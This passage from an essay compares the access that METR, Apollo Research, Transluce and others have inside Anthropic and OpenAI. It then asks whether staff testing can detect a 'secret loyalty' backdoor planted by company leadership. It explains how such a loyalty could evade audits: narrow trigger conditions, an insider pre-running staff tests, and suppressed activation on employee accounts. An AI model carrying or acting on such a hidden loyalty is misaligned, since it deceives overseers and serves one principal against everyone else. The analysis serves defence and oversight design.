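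Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Reuters reported the terms in *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organizations. Some of the details come from the evaluators, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

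| Evaluator and developer | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
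| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, checkpoints and training data | OpenAI chooses which employees they may talk to and can withhold some information |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected alignment tests | Can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
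| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's position at Anthropic is the closest to what the companies promised. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. The ban on architecture details may still rule out some of the white-box tests described earlier, since a tester needs to know how a model is built to interpret its weights.

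The OpenAI arrangements are narrower. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's, though it and OpenAI intend a broader assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the program doesn't meet Altman's September commitment. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI itself describes METR's assessment as less expansive than the one METR proposed. METR wanted the access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would have, which would include training code. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

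For the engineer, the rules on talking to evaluators matter more than the rules on access. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report. NPR reports that OpenAI employees without advance approval from the company can contact Apollo's team, but the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Staff would probably mention odd answers there first, so evaluators can't collect the scattered reports that make pooled use informative.

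A query test avoids one of these restrictions. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* says Apollo can query intermediate checkpoints. If the engineer's suspicion concerns a model within Apollo's scope, Apollo could rerun the prompts and report its own result instead of the engineer's account.

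None of the OpenAI assessments is mainly about secret loyalties. Apollo is investigating whether models could work against their developer's intentions. If the developer's leadership planted a loyalty, it would be consistent with those intentions, at least as the leadership understands them, so an evaluator might find no subversion in a model that serves the chief executive. Evaluators also rely on the company for access and data, and at OpenAI the company chooses which employees they may talk to. In the scenario from *AI-Enabled Coups*, the suspects might control all three.

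### Deterrent or false comfort

One argument for encouraging staff to test is that it deters people from planting a loyalty. An attacker can't prepare for whatever 3,000 people might try the way they could for a known test suite. Suppose there are 10,000 plausible pairings of principal and condition. An engineer who tests 180 of them has a 1.8% chance of including the right one. If 50 engineers each choose 180 pairings at random, the chance that at least one of them includes it is about 60%. To avoid detection, the attacker has to narrow the condition, for example by requiring four unlikely facts to coincide, but a loyalty that appears so rarely won't gain its principal much.

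The opposing argument is that clean tests give false comfort. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that query access alone is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Lamerton and Roger cite this argument, and their audits support it because the auditors found nothing until they knew the principal. An attacker inside the company can run the staff's tests first and keep the loyalty from activating on employee accounts. Management could then point to thousands of daily users who have found nothing, although most of them have never met the condition that triggers the loyalty.

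Deterrence also depends on people being willing to report what they find, because an attacker who expects employees to stay silent has little reason to fear their tests. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote after the October firings that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that the firings show the danger of relying on companies to regulate themselves.

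The deterrence argument is strongest when the engineers choose different cells and keep them private. If all 50 use the same published list, the chance of including the right pairing falls from 60% back to 1.8%, and an attacker who has read the list can make it zero. Clean results give false comfort when a company uses them to justify a release. The company can avoid much of this by acting on the differences staff find and giving a lack of reports almost no weight in release decisions.
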